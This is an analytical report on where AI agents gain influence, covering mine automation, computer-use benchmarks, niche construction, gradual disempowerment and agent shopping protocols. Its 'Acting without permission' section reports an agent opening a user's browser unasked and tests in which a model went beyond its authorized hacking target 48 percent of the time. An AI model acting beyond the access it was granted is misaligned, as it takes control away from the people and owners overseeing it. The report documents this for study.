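Better data is the least convincing explanation for mining's lead over construction. Software has been assigning trucks to diggers at some mines since about 1980, so mines had good data on their trucks nearly thirty years before driverless trucks arrived. Construction also has rich data. The British government has required detailed digital models for its own building projects since 2016, but driverless excavators did not follow. However, those models describe the building as designed, and a driverless machine needs the current positions of the trench and the workers.

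Site control explains more, but scale and high wages also favor automation at mines. A haul truck runs day and night, so it needs about four drivers, and a remote mine has to fly them in and house them. The next table compares a mine with a building site using invented but plausible figures. Running a machine without an operator costs $25,000 a year on the building site and $100,000 at the mine. "Preparation" covers mapping, radio coverage, position devices and fencing. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out accidents and the price of converting the machines.

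| Illustrative site | Saving per year | Life of site | Preparation | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine: 40 trucks, 4 drivers each at $150,000 | $20 million | 20 years | $30 million | +$370 million |
| Building site: 4 machines, 1 operator each at $100,000 | $300,000 | 18 months | $1 million | −$550,000 |
| The same, with data that halves preparation | $300,000 | 18 months | $500,000 | −$50,000 |
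| The same, with operators paid $150,000 | $500,000 | 18 months | $1 million | −$250,000 |
| The same, with 12 machines | $900,000 | 18 months | $1 million | +$350,000 |
| The same, lasting 5 years | $300,000 | 5 years | $1 million | +$500,000 |

With these numbers, a larger or longer project would be enough on its own, but neither better data nor higher wages would be, though other numbers could change that. A builder has to prepare a new site for every building, while a mining company prepares a site once and uses it for decades. Site control and scale are therefore hard to separate, because scale makes control affordable.

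A few comparisons slightly separate the effect of site control from the effects of scale and labour costs. Stone quarries are about as closed as mines and do nearly the same work, but they are smaller and usually close enough to a town for drivers to go home at night. Caterpillar, one of the main suppliers of driverless haul trucks, started its first project in a US quarry only in the 2020s, well over a decade after the trucks reached large mines. A lack of site control can't explain that delay, so scale and labour costs must matter. Solar farms, by contrast, are part of the construction industry but were automated before ordinary building sites, and they are large, repetitive and easy to fence.

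Wages can't be the whole explanation either. Chinese coal mines have recently added driverless trucks very quickly, even though truck drivers there earn much less than in Australia. Safety rules and government support for the technology may have given the mines other reasons to adopt it.

Within physical industries, the amount of digital data poorly predicts where machines act alone. A better forecast would combine how much control the owner has over the site with how many times the machine will repeat the same job there. This is still a version of the access hypothesis, but a survey of cloud services and digital records won't measure either factor.

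General-purpose agents may eventually benefit from this older automation. At a mine, central software already sets the destination of every driverless truck, so an agent with permission to use that software could redirect the whole fleet at once. On most building sites, an agent would have to phone the subcontractor and ask someone to move the excavator.

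## Can agents work where no machine interface exists?

A clerk can work without an API by reading the screen, typing, and phoning someone when the program can't do the job. If an AI agent could use a screen, a keyboard and a telephone as well as the clerk does, it could work in the same office without anyone building a connection. The connection costs that differ from one sector to another would then mostly disappear.

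The possibility that agents can work without a machine interface is a serious objection to the hypothesis, and AI companies now sell products based on this idea. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary software. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as an alternative to building a dedicated API integration for every application. Tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer also accounted for most of the growth in action tools that Stein measured.

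### How an agent uses a screen

Suppose the hospital with the 1,840-euro cleaning bill keeps its accounts in a twenty-year-old program that has no API. A computer-use agent, which works through screens made for people, first takes a screenshot. The model finds the "New invoice" button in the picture and gives its position, say 412 pixels from the left and 88 from the top. Ordinary software moves the mouse there and clicks. The agent takes another screenshot to check that a blank form has opened, types in the amount, and continues until the program confirms that the invoice is saved. On web pages, the agent may also receive the page's underlying structure, which identifies the buttons and boxes. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which presents a family of such agents, calls screen control the "last mile" for functions that applications don't offer to other programs.

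Software made for people can slow an agent down. An agent usually waits two or three seconds between acting and seeing the result. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, cut this wait to a few hundredths of a second at most, but GPT-6 Astra then took 99 seconds per task instead of 90. Some screenshots arrived before the program had reacted. In one case the agent opened a "Save As" window, but the screenshot didn't show it yet, and the agent didn't look again for almost six seconds.

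Long before computer-use agents, companies automated work done on screens. In the 2010s, many banks and insurers used robotic process automation, in which a script repeats a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes. The script finds a button by its position or by its name in the program's code. If a redesign moves or renames the button, the script stops or clicks on whatever is there now. A computer-use agent looks for a button that seems to mean "submit", so it can often cope with the new page. The script is still cheaper and more predictable on a page that never changes.

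### Short tasks

The best-known test of computer use is *OSWorld*, which contains 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. When it appeared in 2024, people completed about 72 percent of the tasks and the best model about 12 percent. Aggarwal and colleagues later tested 56 combinations of model and settings on a representative subset of 50 tasks, and the highest score was 91.6 percent. The fastest of the top scorers averaged about two minutes per task, close to the human median of 112 seconds. A clerk who did the same task every day would presumably score higher than 72 percent.

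| Test | Agent | Score | Average time | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | GPT-6 Astra | 91.6% | 2 minutes | $0.71 |
| OSWorld | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.6% | 2 minutes | $0.11 |
| OSWorld | GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.8% | 1 minute | $0.01 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (longer tasks) | GPT-6 Astra | 75.0% | 15 minutes | $7.39 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (longer tasks) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.9% | 34 minutes | $2.91 |
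| OSWorld 2.0 (longer tasks) | Muse Spark 1.3 | 34.0% | 25 minutes | $0.39 |

*Selected settings from Aggarwal and colleagues. Scores include credit for partly finished tasks.*

An agent that scores about 91 percent may succeed consistently on most tasks and fail consistently on a few. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 tasks, it fully completed 42 tasks every time and two tasks four times, but never fully completed the other six. If it had been equally likely to complete each task, it would have completed only about 25 of them all five times, and it would almost certainly have completed every task at least once.

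A firm can find out fairly quickly whether an agent can do a particular job at all, but establishing that its error rate is low takes much longer. An agent that fails 10 percent of the time still has a 59 percent chance of completing five runs without a mistake.

In the cost model, working through a screen lowers the connection cost but raises the running cost and probably the error rate. The hospital chain with 100,000 bills a year saved $180,000 in the first year after paying $50,000 for an API connection. Suppose a screen agent needs only $5,000 of setup and testing but costs 53 cents per bill, GPT-6 Astra's cost per OSWorld task on its lowest reasoning setting. With the other figures unchanged, the screen agent saves more than the API agent if it gets fewer than about 1.1 percent of bills wrong, and loses money above about 2.9 percent. The higher running cost hardly matters, but to save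 more, the screen agent has to be nearly as accurate as the API agent, which got 1 percent of bills wrong.

### Tasks that take an hour or more

Much office work takes longer than two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent must follow a PDF guide, use an old reimbursement portal, match receipts with email and bank records, find employee details in an earlier report, and respond to a new email that changes the claim.

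Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent's partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes, and its strict score is the share of tasks on which it passes every checkpoint. Epoch AI uses the strict score in its chart of results.

In June 2026, the best agent in the benchmark's tests had a partial score of 54.8 percent and a strict score of 20.6 percent, at about $72 per task. By late November, Steel.dev, which tracks published results, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9 percent partial and 41.7 percent strict. Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading for that run. The next-best strict score was 32.0 percent, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. That model's partial score was 67 percent in Meta's setup but no higher than 34 percent in Aggarwal and colleagues' runs, so the software around a model and the choice of tasks can greatly affect its score.

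When agents finish these tasks, they are faster than people, who take 1.6 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts the model's time at roughly 40 minutes per task, and Aggarwal and colleagues measured 15 minutes on a different selection of tasks.

Unfinished work can cancel out the saving. Suppose a person earns $30 an hour, so a 1.6-hour task costs $48. An agent attempts it for $7, and someone spends 20 minutes ($10) checking the result. If the agent finishes a third of the tasks and people redo the rest from scratch, the average cost is $49 per task. If it finishes half, the average falls to $41. People could often reduce the cost by building on what the agent had done, but they would first have to find out what was missing.

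The models tested in June could click and type well enough. They failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed instead of asking, or didn't check their work. In the benchmark's comparison of models by task length, none completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

An agent can read records and operate controls through a screen, but much of the workflow may never appear there. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes a project with a contract software company to train agents on contracting work, partly so that they learn to follow a company's business rules. General skill at using a computer evidently doesn't teach them those rules. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*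 that none met the organization's standard for an employee. The test doesn't isolate screen use, so poor judgment may explain as much of the result as trouble with the software.

Agents also avoid the screen when they can. On OSWorld 2.0, 78 percent of GPT-5.5's activity involved code, APIs and files. The model did well on tasks with structured interfaces and worse when a requirement appeared only on the screen. Machine interfaces therefore still seem to help agents that can work without them.

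The web services in OSWorld 2.0 are copies that, unlike some real websites, don't change their layout or block automated visitors. Live websites are a harder test in that respect. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 80 percent on 100 tasks across live websites, at a total cost of $580.87. That is almost $6 per task, compared with $4 per bill for the hospital chain's clerks, though the tasks were more varied than entering a bill.

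### How small errors add up

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, and a single failed step ruins the result. The chance of completing n steps is then

P = rⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 50-step task 61 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9 percent per step, it completes the task 95 percent of the time.

An agent that notices a mistake can often correct it. If it corrects a share q of its errors, the chance that a step leaves an uncorrected error falls from 1 − r to (1 − r)(1 − q). The table starts from 99 percent reliability per step and adds a 300-step task, because Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per OSWorld 2.0 task.

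| Errors the agent repairs | Reliability after repairs | 50 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 61% | 5% |
| Half | 99.5% | 78% | 22% |
| Nine in ten | 99.9% | 95% | 74% |

*Own calculation.*

Repairing 90 percent of errors helps exactly as much as making 90 percent fewer. The models in the June tests had plenty of room to improve at this, since they spent less than 7 percent of their activity recovering from errors and repairing them.

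However, the formula exaggerates the role of chance. In the repeated OSWorld runs, GPT-6 Astra mostly failed the same tasks each time, so particular obstacles seem to have stopped it. An agent that doesn't know a rule, for example, will break it again on the next attempt. GPT-6 Astra fully completed 87.2 percent of tasks in a single attempt, and only 88.0 percent when any success in five attempts counted.

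To repair an error, an agent must also be able to see it and undo it. It can correct a wrong amount on a form until it presses "Submit". After that, the screen may show only "Payment sent", whether or not the money went to the right supplier.

### Telephones and hired hands

An agent can phone a business that has no usable website. Usually, one program turns the other person's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program speaks it. Some newer models process the audio directly. Freight brokers such as Fura Freight and C.H. Robinson already use telephone agents.

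When an agent works by phone, someone else usually has to take the final action. A builder's agent can order 14 pallets of bricks, but a sales clerk has to enter the order and may mishear it or hang up. The agent can check the order by repeating it back to the clerk, much as it would take a second screenshot to check an action on a screen. Calls also take up other people's time, and Stein warns that agents with telephone tools could flood emergency lines meant for human callers.

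An agent could also pay people to do physical work. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and asked Andon Labs staff to restock it. The shop lost money. The staff were part of the experiment, and there are few well-documented cases of agents hiring strangers for errands.

Agents could still gain influence in manual trades by hiring people, because influence depends on who decides. An agent that chooses which of a landlord's 20 boilers to replace, and books the fitters, has made a consequential decision without doing any of the physical work. But the landlord still pays the fitters and saves only a manager's time, so the financial gain is smaller than in an office where the agent does the whole job. The fitters also decide what to do when the pipes don't match the plan.

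### Acting without permission

Most of an agent's influence comes from delegated authority. But an agent that can operate whatever it can reach may also gain influence by acting without permission.

An agent's access is harder to limit when it works through screens designed for people. With a suitable API, a hospital could issue a key that lets an agent read invoices and pay bills under 500 euros, and nothing else. An agent working in a clerk's logged-in session can open every menu the clerk can, including the one for changing suppliers' bank details. The hospital could give the agent its own restricted account, but an old program may not offer such precise limits.

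The line between the two kinds of influence isn't always clear. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Code to find out why a page had an unwanted scrollbar, then left his computer. When he came back, the agent was opening his Firefox browser and navigating to the problem. It was still working on the task he had given it, but he had not told it to use a browser and had thought it couldn't control one.

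OpenAI tested what its models do when a hacking task is difficult or impossible within the permitted limits. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. On a separate test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the rate of bad outcomes was 22.0 percent for Sol and 2.4 percent for Astra. The improvement is large, but a single bad outcome can do serious damage when an agent handles thousands of tasks.

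The influence formula counts unauthorized actions because it doesn't depend on anyone's consent, but they are probably a tiny share of the total. Where they occur should depend on which systems agents can reach and how well the owners of those systems protect them, since a manager's refusal to delegate doesn't stop an agent that ignores it.

### From APIs to screens

Agents can now do many short office tasks without an API. Whether people do the work on a screen may now predict agents' influence better than whether an API exists. Ports release some containers through local websites, and warehouses take bookings through theirs. Agents may be able to use these sites long before the industry agrees on an API standard, but they still can't process a paper bill of lading.

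As agents make fewer mistakes on long tasks, offices with poorly connected software should catch up with software development in using agents, while manual work would still lag. APIs would still have an advantage where errors are expensive or where a firm wants strict limits on what its agents can do.

Extending the hypothesis to all work people do on computers would be a significant retreat from the original, which ranks sectors by how well software could already use their systems. The broader version is also harder to distinguish from an explanation based on capability, because models are generally better at computer work than at manual work. Unlike the original, it implies that the share of working hours people spend at a computer should predict agents' influence better than the share of firms with digital records. The two measures differ in construction, where most American firms keep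 some digital records but most people on a building site spend little of the day at a screen.

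## Do institutions rebuild themselves to suit agents?

Institutions can change their systems in response to agents. For example, a shop can add a checkout for agents, or a newspaper can block them. How accessible a sector is to machines when agents arrive may therefore be a poor guide to how accessible it is ten years later. If agent use leads to more access and access leads to more use, a small early lead could become a large one. But sectors that start behind could also catch up, since they have the most left to open.

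Biologists study a similar feedback called niche construction, in which organisms change their surroundings and so change the selection pressures on themselves and others.

### Milk, cattle and genes

In the 1980s, the biologist Richard Lewontin argued that organisms help create the environments they adapt to. John Odling-Smee coined the term "niche construction" in 1988, according to *The niche construction perspective*, an online guide to the field. In a 2003 book, he, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman ranked niche construction "after natural selection, as a second major participant in evolution", according to *Niche Markets* (Manning and Godfray, 2004).

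Dairy farming is the best-researched human example. All babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but only some adults can. When people began to keep animals for milk, adults who could digest it had an advantage and left more descendants, so the gene variants responsible spread. Children inherited those genes, along with the herds, pastures and knowledge of farming that kept the advantage going. Biologists call this second inheritance "ecological inheritance".

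*An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) counts a case as niche construction if an organism significantly changes its environment and the change alters the selection pressures on some organism. To show that niche construction affected evolution, researchers must also find a population that evolved in response. Dairy farming meets all three criteria, but for many nests and burrows nobody has yet shown any effect on evolution.

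Anyone who claims that agents cause institutions to open their systems must also show that the agents came first. Many biologists once got a similar order wrong. They thought that the gene variants that let adults digest milk spread before dairy farming began. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) reports that later research found farming came first.

Among Scott-Phillips and colleagues, Laland advocates niche construction theory and the other four are sceptics. All five agree that niche construction happens, but they disagree about whether it changes evolutionary theory. The sceptics compare dairy farming to a change in climate, since both alter which genes natural selection favours. They want niche construction theory to predict something that standard evolutionary theory couldn't explain. Laland replies that a climate doesn't depend on the organisms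 it affects, whereas farming and the genes for digesting milk developed together. Fogarty (2024), in *Niche Construction*, still treats how much the process matters for evolution as an open question.

### From farms to firms

Suppose the hospital chain uses an agent to pay its bills and then requires suppliers to send structured invoices so that the agent makes fewer mistakes. The suppliers' other customers can now use agents more cheaply too, and when a better model comes out, it can read the same invoices. This would be a fair parallel to niche construction, because agent use caused a change that made agents more useful, and their use grew as a result. The EU's invoicing rules could have the same effect, but they would not be an example, because legislators adopted them largely to fight fraud.

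*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) compares a firm's routines to genes, since both store knowledge and change under competition. The comparison is limited because, as Harré notes, routines operate within rules that people deliberately design, and institutional knowledge also spreads between organizations. A firm can copy a competitor's checkout next month, without waiting the many generations that a gene variant takes to spread.

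Firms can also plan, so they can build for agents before any arrive, or foresee the feedback and refuse to take part. Biology has a rough equivalent of refusal in "counteractive" niche construction, in which organisms cancel out a change in their surroundings. Wasps, for example, cool an overheated nest with drops of water. The equivalence is only rough because firms can also use lawyers and terms of service.

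So far, people have done most of the rebuilding, although agents help write more and more of the connectors. Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University argues in *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves* (2026) that AI is also beginning to shape the rules of markets. For example, AI systems can test millions of possible auction rules and pick those that work best in simulation. His article gives no specific case of agents rewriting rules they later acted under.

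The sceptics' complaint about biology applies even more strongly to firms. Economists can already explain that a firm connects an agent because the savings exceed the connection cost. Niche construction adds to that explanation only when one firm's rebuilding changes the costs of firms that had no part in the decision, as with the hospital chain's invoices. This creates a problem, because others can benefit without paying. *Niche construction in ecology* describes a 2009 model in which organisms build a shared resource and competition tends to eliminate the builders. A retailer that pays to standardize its product data may likewise help agents that send customers to its competitors.

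### Floridi's dishwasher

The philosopher Luciano Floridi made a related argument about AI long before language-model agents. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (2011), he held that engineers had become very good at reproducing the results of intelligence but had made no progress towards producing intelligence itself. He therefore had to explain how unintelligent machines could do more and more.

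Floridi argued that people had changed the surroundings of machines to suit them. He called this "enveloping", from the robotics term "envelope", the space that a robot can reach. Dishwasher manufacturers, for example, built a closed box in which jets of water and a timer are enough, rather than a humanoid robot that washes dishes at the sink. Factories did much the same around their robots, and Floridi thought the practice had since spread to the world at large. In his view, driverless vehicles were getting around more easily because their surroundings had become better suited to limited machines. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* summarizes a later version of the argument, in which AI succeeds by separating the ability to act from intelligence.

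Floridi worried that people would have to adjust to the machines because nothing else would work. Patients already face this problem when their surnames don't fit a hospital's online form.

Driverless trucks in closed mines fit his account closely, but ordinary roads are a harder case. In *AI and the path to envelopment*, Robbins (2019) describes what a full envelope for cars would require: road signs that send signals, only driverless cars, and no pedestrians or cyclists on the road. Robbins points out that an envelope can itself be unethical, and that a society should know what the envelope involves before deciding whether the machine is worth it.

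The bigger problem is that Floridi's explanation assumes machines will stay limited. Waymo's driverless taxis now carry passengers among pedestrians and cyclists in several American cities, though they still rely on detailed maps. Agents that can use ordinary screens likewise give an office less reason to build an API. In *AGENTWORLD*, Bratton describes agents adapting instead to niches that people built for one another. He suggests that humanoid robots may succeed because factories and homes already suit human bodies, and that AI models take on human manners for the same reason.

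Institutions may build envelopes even for very capable agents, because an envelope also limits what an agent can do. Robbins argues that people can accept a machine whose reasoning they don't understand if they know its possible inputs, outputs and boundaries. An API key that lets an agent pay only bills under 500 euros is one such envelope. As agents improve, institutions may build fewer interfaces to help them and more to restrain them.

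### Institutions that need people less

The "gradual disempowerment" argument goes much further than Floridi's. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, competition will push institutions to use it, even if no AI system seeks power. Institutions then have less reason to look after people, and votes and consumer choices have less effect. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others, since money influences politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a sudden takeover.

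A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed. If most of its revenue came from a few companies that run agents, that reason would weaken, although voters could still remove the government. In terms of niche construction, institutions would adapt to agents so thoroughly that they no longer suited people.

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) calls this one of the smarter arguments on the subject but finds it unpersuasive. The post argues that a society united against one person could take everything from that person, but this rarely happens because people don't collude that well. It says AI systems in China and America also seem unlikely to collude, so checks and balances should survive. This is a better reply to fears of a coordinated takeover than to Kulveit and colleagues. Their argument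 doesn't require collusion, because a thousand firms can each replace their staff for their own reasons.

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* identifies a weak step in the argument that losing wages would disempower humanity. People who no longer earn wages could still own the companies, land and shares that produce income, so a small group of owners and officials might hold most of the power while everyone else lost it. That would be grave, but it isn't the disempowerment of all humanity. The post adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI reliably served human interests.

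This objection seems right about ownership, but ownership differs from agent influence. If three people owned every company in a sector and their agents made all the decisions, agent influence as defined here would be close to total.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' argument includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In his view, societies notice what is happening to them, and people organize, strike, vote and pass laws in response. He also expects some of the conflict to begin before the technology arrives, because people respond to what they think is coming. His historical analogies don't show how strong the resistance will be, but a model of how agents spread should at least include it.

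### A model of the feedback

The simplest version of the feedback has no resistance. Let x be a sector's machine access and y its agent use, both on a scale from 0 to 1. After each round,

x′ = x + a·y(1 − x)

y′ = y + b·x·y(1 − y)

In the top line, agent use opens some of the access that is still closed. In the bottom line, use spreads faster where access is higher and slows as it nears its ceiling. The constants a and b set the strength of each effect. The table uses invented values, a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, and a round has no fixed length. Agent use starts at 5 percent in both sectors.

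| Round | High-access sector: access | High-access sector: use | Low-access sector: access | Low-access sector: use | Gap in use | Low-access sector: use if access never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5% | 20% | 5% | 0 | 5% |
| 6 | 83% | 40% | 26% | 10% | 30 | 9% |
| 12 | 93% | 96% | 38% | 24% | 72 | 17% |
| 16 | 97% | 100% | 52% | 46% | 54 | 25% |
| 20 | 99% | 100% | 71% | 79% | 21 | 35% |
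| 24 | 100% | 100% | 87% | 98% | 2 | 46% |

*Illustrative calculation with invented constants. Gaps are in percentage points.*

The gap in use widens as long as x·y(1 − y) is larger in the high-access sector, which here is until round 12. By then that sector has almost no room left to grow, and the other sector begins to catch up.

Rebuilding helps the low-access sector far more. If access never changed, that sector's use in round 20 would be 35 percent instead of 79 percent. The high-access sector would reach 83 percent by round 10 without rebuilding, compared with 86 percent with it. In this model, the early lead comes from the access that existed beforehand, and niche construction reduces that lead rather than locking it in. So prior access should predict when agents gain influence better than it predicts where they end up.

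The model has obvious faults. Use eventually exceeds access, which would be impossible if agents could act only through machine interfaces, so the figures are better read as index levels than as shares of actions. Neither x nor y can fall. Both sectors also have the same a, although a port may need fifty other firms to agree before it can open a system, which a software company can do in an afternoon.

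### What firms have built for agents

MCP is the clearest example of institutions building for agents. OpenAI and Google adopted the standard in the spring of 2025, even though their competitor Anthropic had created it. That December, Anthropic gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. TradeLens never overcame the suspicion that it served one shipping line, and giving MCP away may have helped it avoid the same problem.

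The number of public tools and their downloads rose together in Stein's data, as the feedback model predicts. But better AI models could have caused both increases, and neither count shows which came first. Software is also a special case because the people who build the connectors often use them themselves, so the benefits don't mostly go to others.

Outside software, developers seem to have published business tools faster than people have started using them, since few people download them.

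Online shopping provides a better test because shops and card networks designed their systems for a person looking at a page and clicking "buy". In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol. A shop that adopts it gives agents a structured list of products and a set of requests they can use to start, change and complete an order. Stripe can issue a payment token that works only for a particular shop and up to a set amount, so the agent never handles the card number. The shop still accepts or declines the order and handles returns.

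Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same month, focuses on proving that a buyer authorised an agent's purchase. For example, someone who wants two concert tickets for under $200 as soon as they go on sale can sign a digital "mandate" with those limits, and the agent can buy the tickets while the buyer is asleep. In a dispute, the bank and the seller can compare the purchase with the mandate. Visa and Mastercard also introduced programmes for agent payments in 2025. In January 2026, Google introduced a broader shopping standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it developed with Shopify, Walmart, Target and others.

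These standards let agents act and let software check what authority an agent has been given, which an ordinary API doesn't do. They are also plainly a response to agents. But companies can support a standard without selling much through it. OpenAI launched a checkout inside ChatGPT alongside its protocol, then pulled back in March 2026, letting shops use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products. People were still mostly paying for the goods themselves, even when agents recommended them.

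Public bodies have begun to build for agents too, mainly by giving them access to records. The US Census Bureau and India's statistics ministry have both released MCP servers that let an AI model look up official figures but not change anything. Both already offered their data online in machine-readable form, so the extra work was probably small. This is what the connection-cost argument predicts.

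Publishers are both adapting their sites to agents and restricting access. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025 and started testing a system that lets sites charge for crawler access. In February 2026, it added a feature that converts web pages into plain, structured text for agents that request it. A newspaper can therefore make its articles easier for machines to read and still require payment for access. Most of this blocking targets crawlers that collect text in bulk, but it can also stop an agent that fetches a single article for a reader.

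### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon has far better digital records than most shops, and software runs nearly every step between an order and the warehouse. It has still tried to keep other companies' shopping agents out. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet whose agent can shop on Amazon from the user's account. The dispute between the two companies became public in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*), and Amazon sued.

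In March 2026, a US court temporarily barred Perplexity's AI shopping agent from Amazon's site, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, overturned the order on 4 August. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court found Amazon unlikely to succeed in its claim that the agent had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) reports that the court treated the user as the one accessing the site through the agent. The court also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

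Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The appeal concerned only whether Amazon could keep the agent out until the lawsuit was decided, and the lawsuit continued after the August ruling (Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web*, 2026).

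Rijo concludes that no statute now lets retailers bar agent traffic. That probably goes too far, because the ruling is one regional court's preliminary view of one kind of claim. It doesn't oblige Amazon to make its pages easy for agents to use, and a shop may still be able to rely on technical barriers or its contract with the customer. But if the court's reasoning holds, a shop that gives a customer access will find it harder to claim that the customer's agent is entering without permission.

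Amazon has reasons to object besides security. It sold more than $50 billion of advertising in 2024, much of it for sponsored products in search results, which are of little use to an agent told to find the cheapest suitable kettle. Amazon does not oppose shopping agents in general. In 2025, it began testing its own, called Buy for Me, which buys products for customers from other companies' websites.

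Other marketplaces have also restricted purchases by agents. Since early 2026, eBay's user agreement has banned agents that place orders without a person's review unless eBay allows them. In 2025, Shopify added a notice to its merchants' sites against automated purchases that skip a final review. Both companies acted when agents made very few purchases, which fits Jedlička's point that people respond to what they expect.

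### Rules that keep a person in place

A shop can reverse its policy on agents within a day, but a law is harder to change. Since January 2025, when a health insurer in California refuses care as medically unnecessary, a licensed physician or other qualified health professional must make the decision, though software may help review the file. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care and from conducting therapy with clients. Both laws apply even if every record is digital and every system has an API.

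English court claims and many European payments already required a person's involvement before agents existed, whereas legislators wrote the new laws with AI in mind. These laws are the closest institutional match to counteractive niche construction, because AI use provoked a change that limits its use. But they achieve little if an insurer's doctor approves every refusal the software proposes.

### Which force is stronger?

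Blocking is easy to add to the model. If owners close a share c of the existing access in each round, the top line becomes

x′ = x + a·y(1 − x) − c·x

With c = 0.05, access in the low-access sector falls at first, because agents open 0.008 in the first round while owners close 0.010. Once use reaches its ceiling, access in both sectors settles at a/(a + c), or 80 percent. If owners close 20 percent in each round, it settles at 50 percent. The long-run level no longer depends on the starting point, but on how much owners want agents in compared with how much they want them out.

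That balance differs a good deal between sectors.

| Sector | What opens systems to agents | What holds agents back | Stronger in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Builders use their own connectors | Mainly firms' own permissions | Opening |
| Official statistics | Agencies want people to use their data | Little, for reading | Opening |
| Freight broking | Faster quotes win business | Partners that still use paper | Opening inside firms, slow between them |
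| Online retail | Shops want the sale | Large marketplaces want to keep the customer | Contested |
| Finance | Card networks want the payments | Liability and identity checks | Opening for advice, restricted for action |
| Publishing | Some publishers sell access | Lost visits and advertising | Restriction, unless the visitor pays |
| Law and health care | Digital files and electronic filing | Signatures, licences and laws that require a person | Opening for drafting, restricted for final decisions |

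*Own assessment.*

Digitization doesn't explain this ranking well. Publishers put almost everything they produce online, and Amazon is more digital than nearly any freight broker. Owners seem to welcome agents that bring them business and resist those that come between them and their customers. A small shop gains a sale when an agent finds it, but a marketplace that earns money from what shoppers see before checkout may lose more than it gains.

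Resistance to agents also tends to focus on their actions. Many people object when an agent buys, prescribes or refuses something, but hardly anyone objects when it reads a census table. Making records easier for agents to read may therefore add little to their influence.

Retail is the sector most likely to change soon, since neither side has a settled advantage. Thousands of small shops use Shopify's software and could accept agents' orders as soon as Shopify allows it. If those shops began taking sales from the marketplaces that keep agents out, the marketplaces would have a strong reason to let agents in too.

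## Does machine access forecast better than rival explanations?

No study shows that machine access forecasts AI agents' influence better than rival explanations do. Machine access is one of the strongest predictors of AI adoption among Danish firms, and when governments opened business records for other reasons, lending changed. But a forecast based on access alone would rank finance above freight broking, where agents currently have more freedom to act.

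### What the rivals predict

Economists most often use task exposure. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock rated O\*NET tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take without lowering quality. Their narrowest score counts only tasks a chatbot could speed up by itself, and their broadest adds tasks that would need extra software built around the model. Exposure predicts that agents will gain influence early in law, accounting and programming, whatever state those sectors' systems are in. It overlaps a little with machine access, because the broadest score assumes someone will build the missing software.

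Another explanation is that agents gain influence where their work is easy to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) distinguishes tasks that agents can do for less than a human wage from tasks whose results people can verify at an acceptable cost. An agent can write a five-year business strategy for a few dollars, but the company may need five years to find out whether it was any good. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) adds that routine work isn't always easy to check. An agent can fix a routine bug alone if existing tests show that the fix works, but a person has to read a routine report to check it. Tests help less with new work, because they can reject a wrong answer without showing what the right one is.

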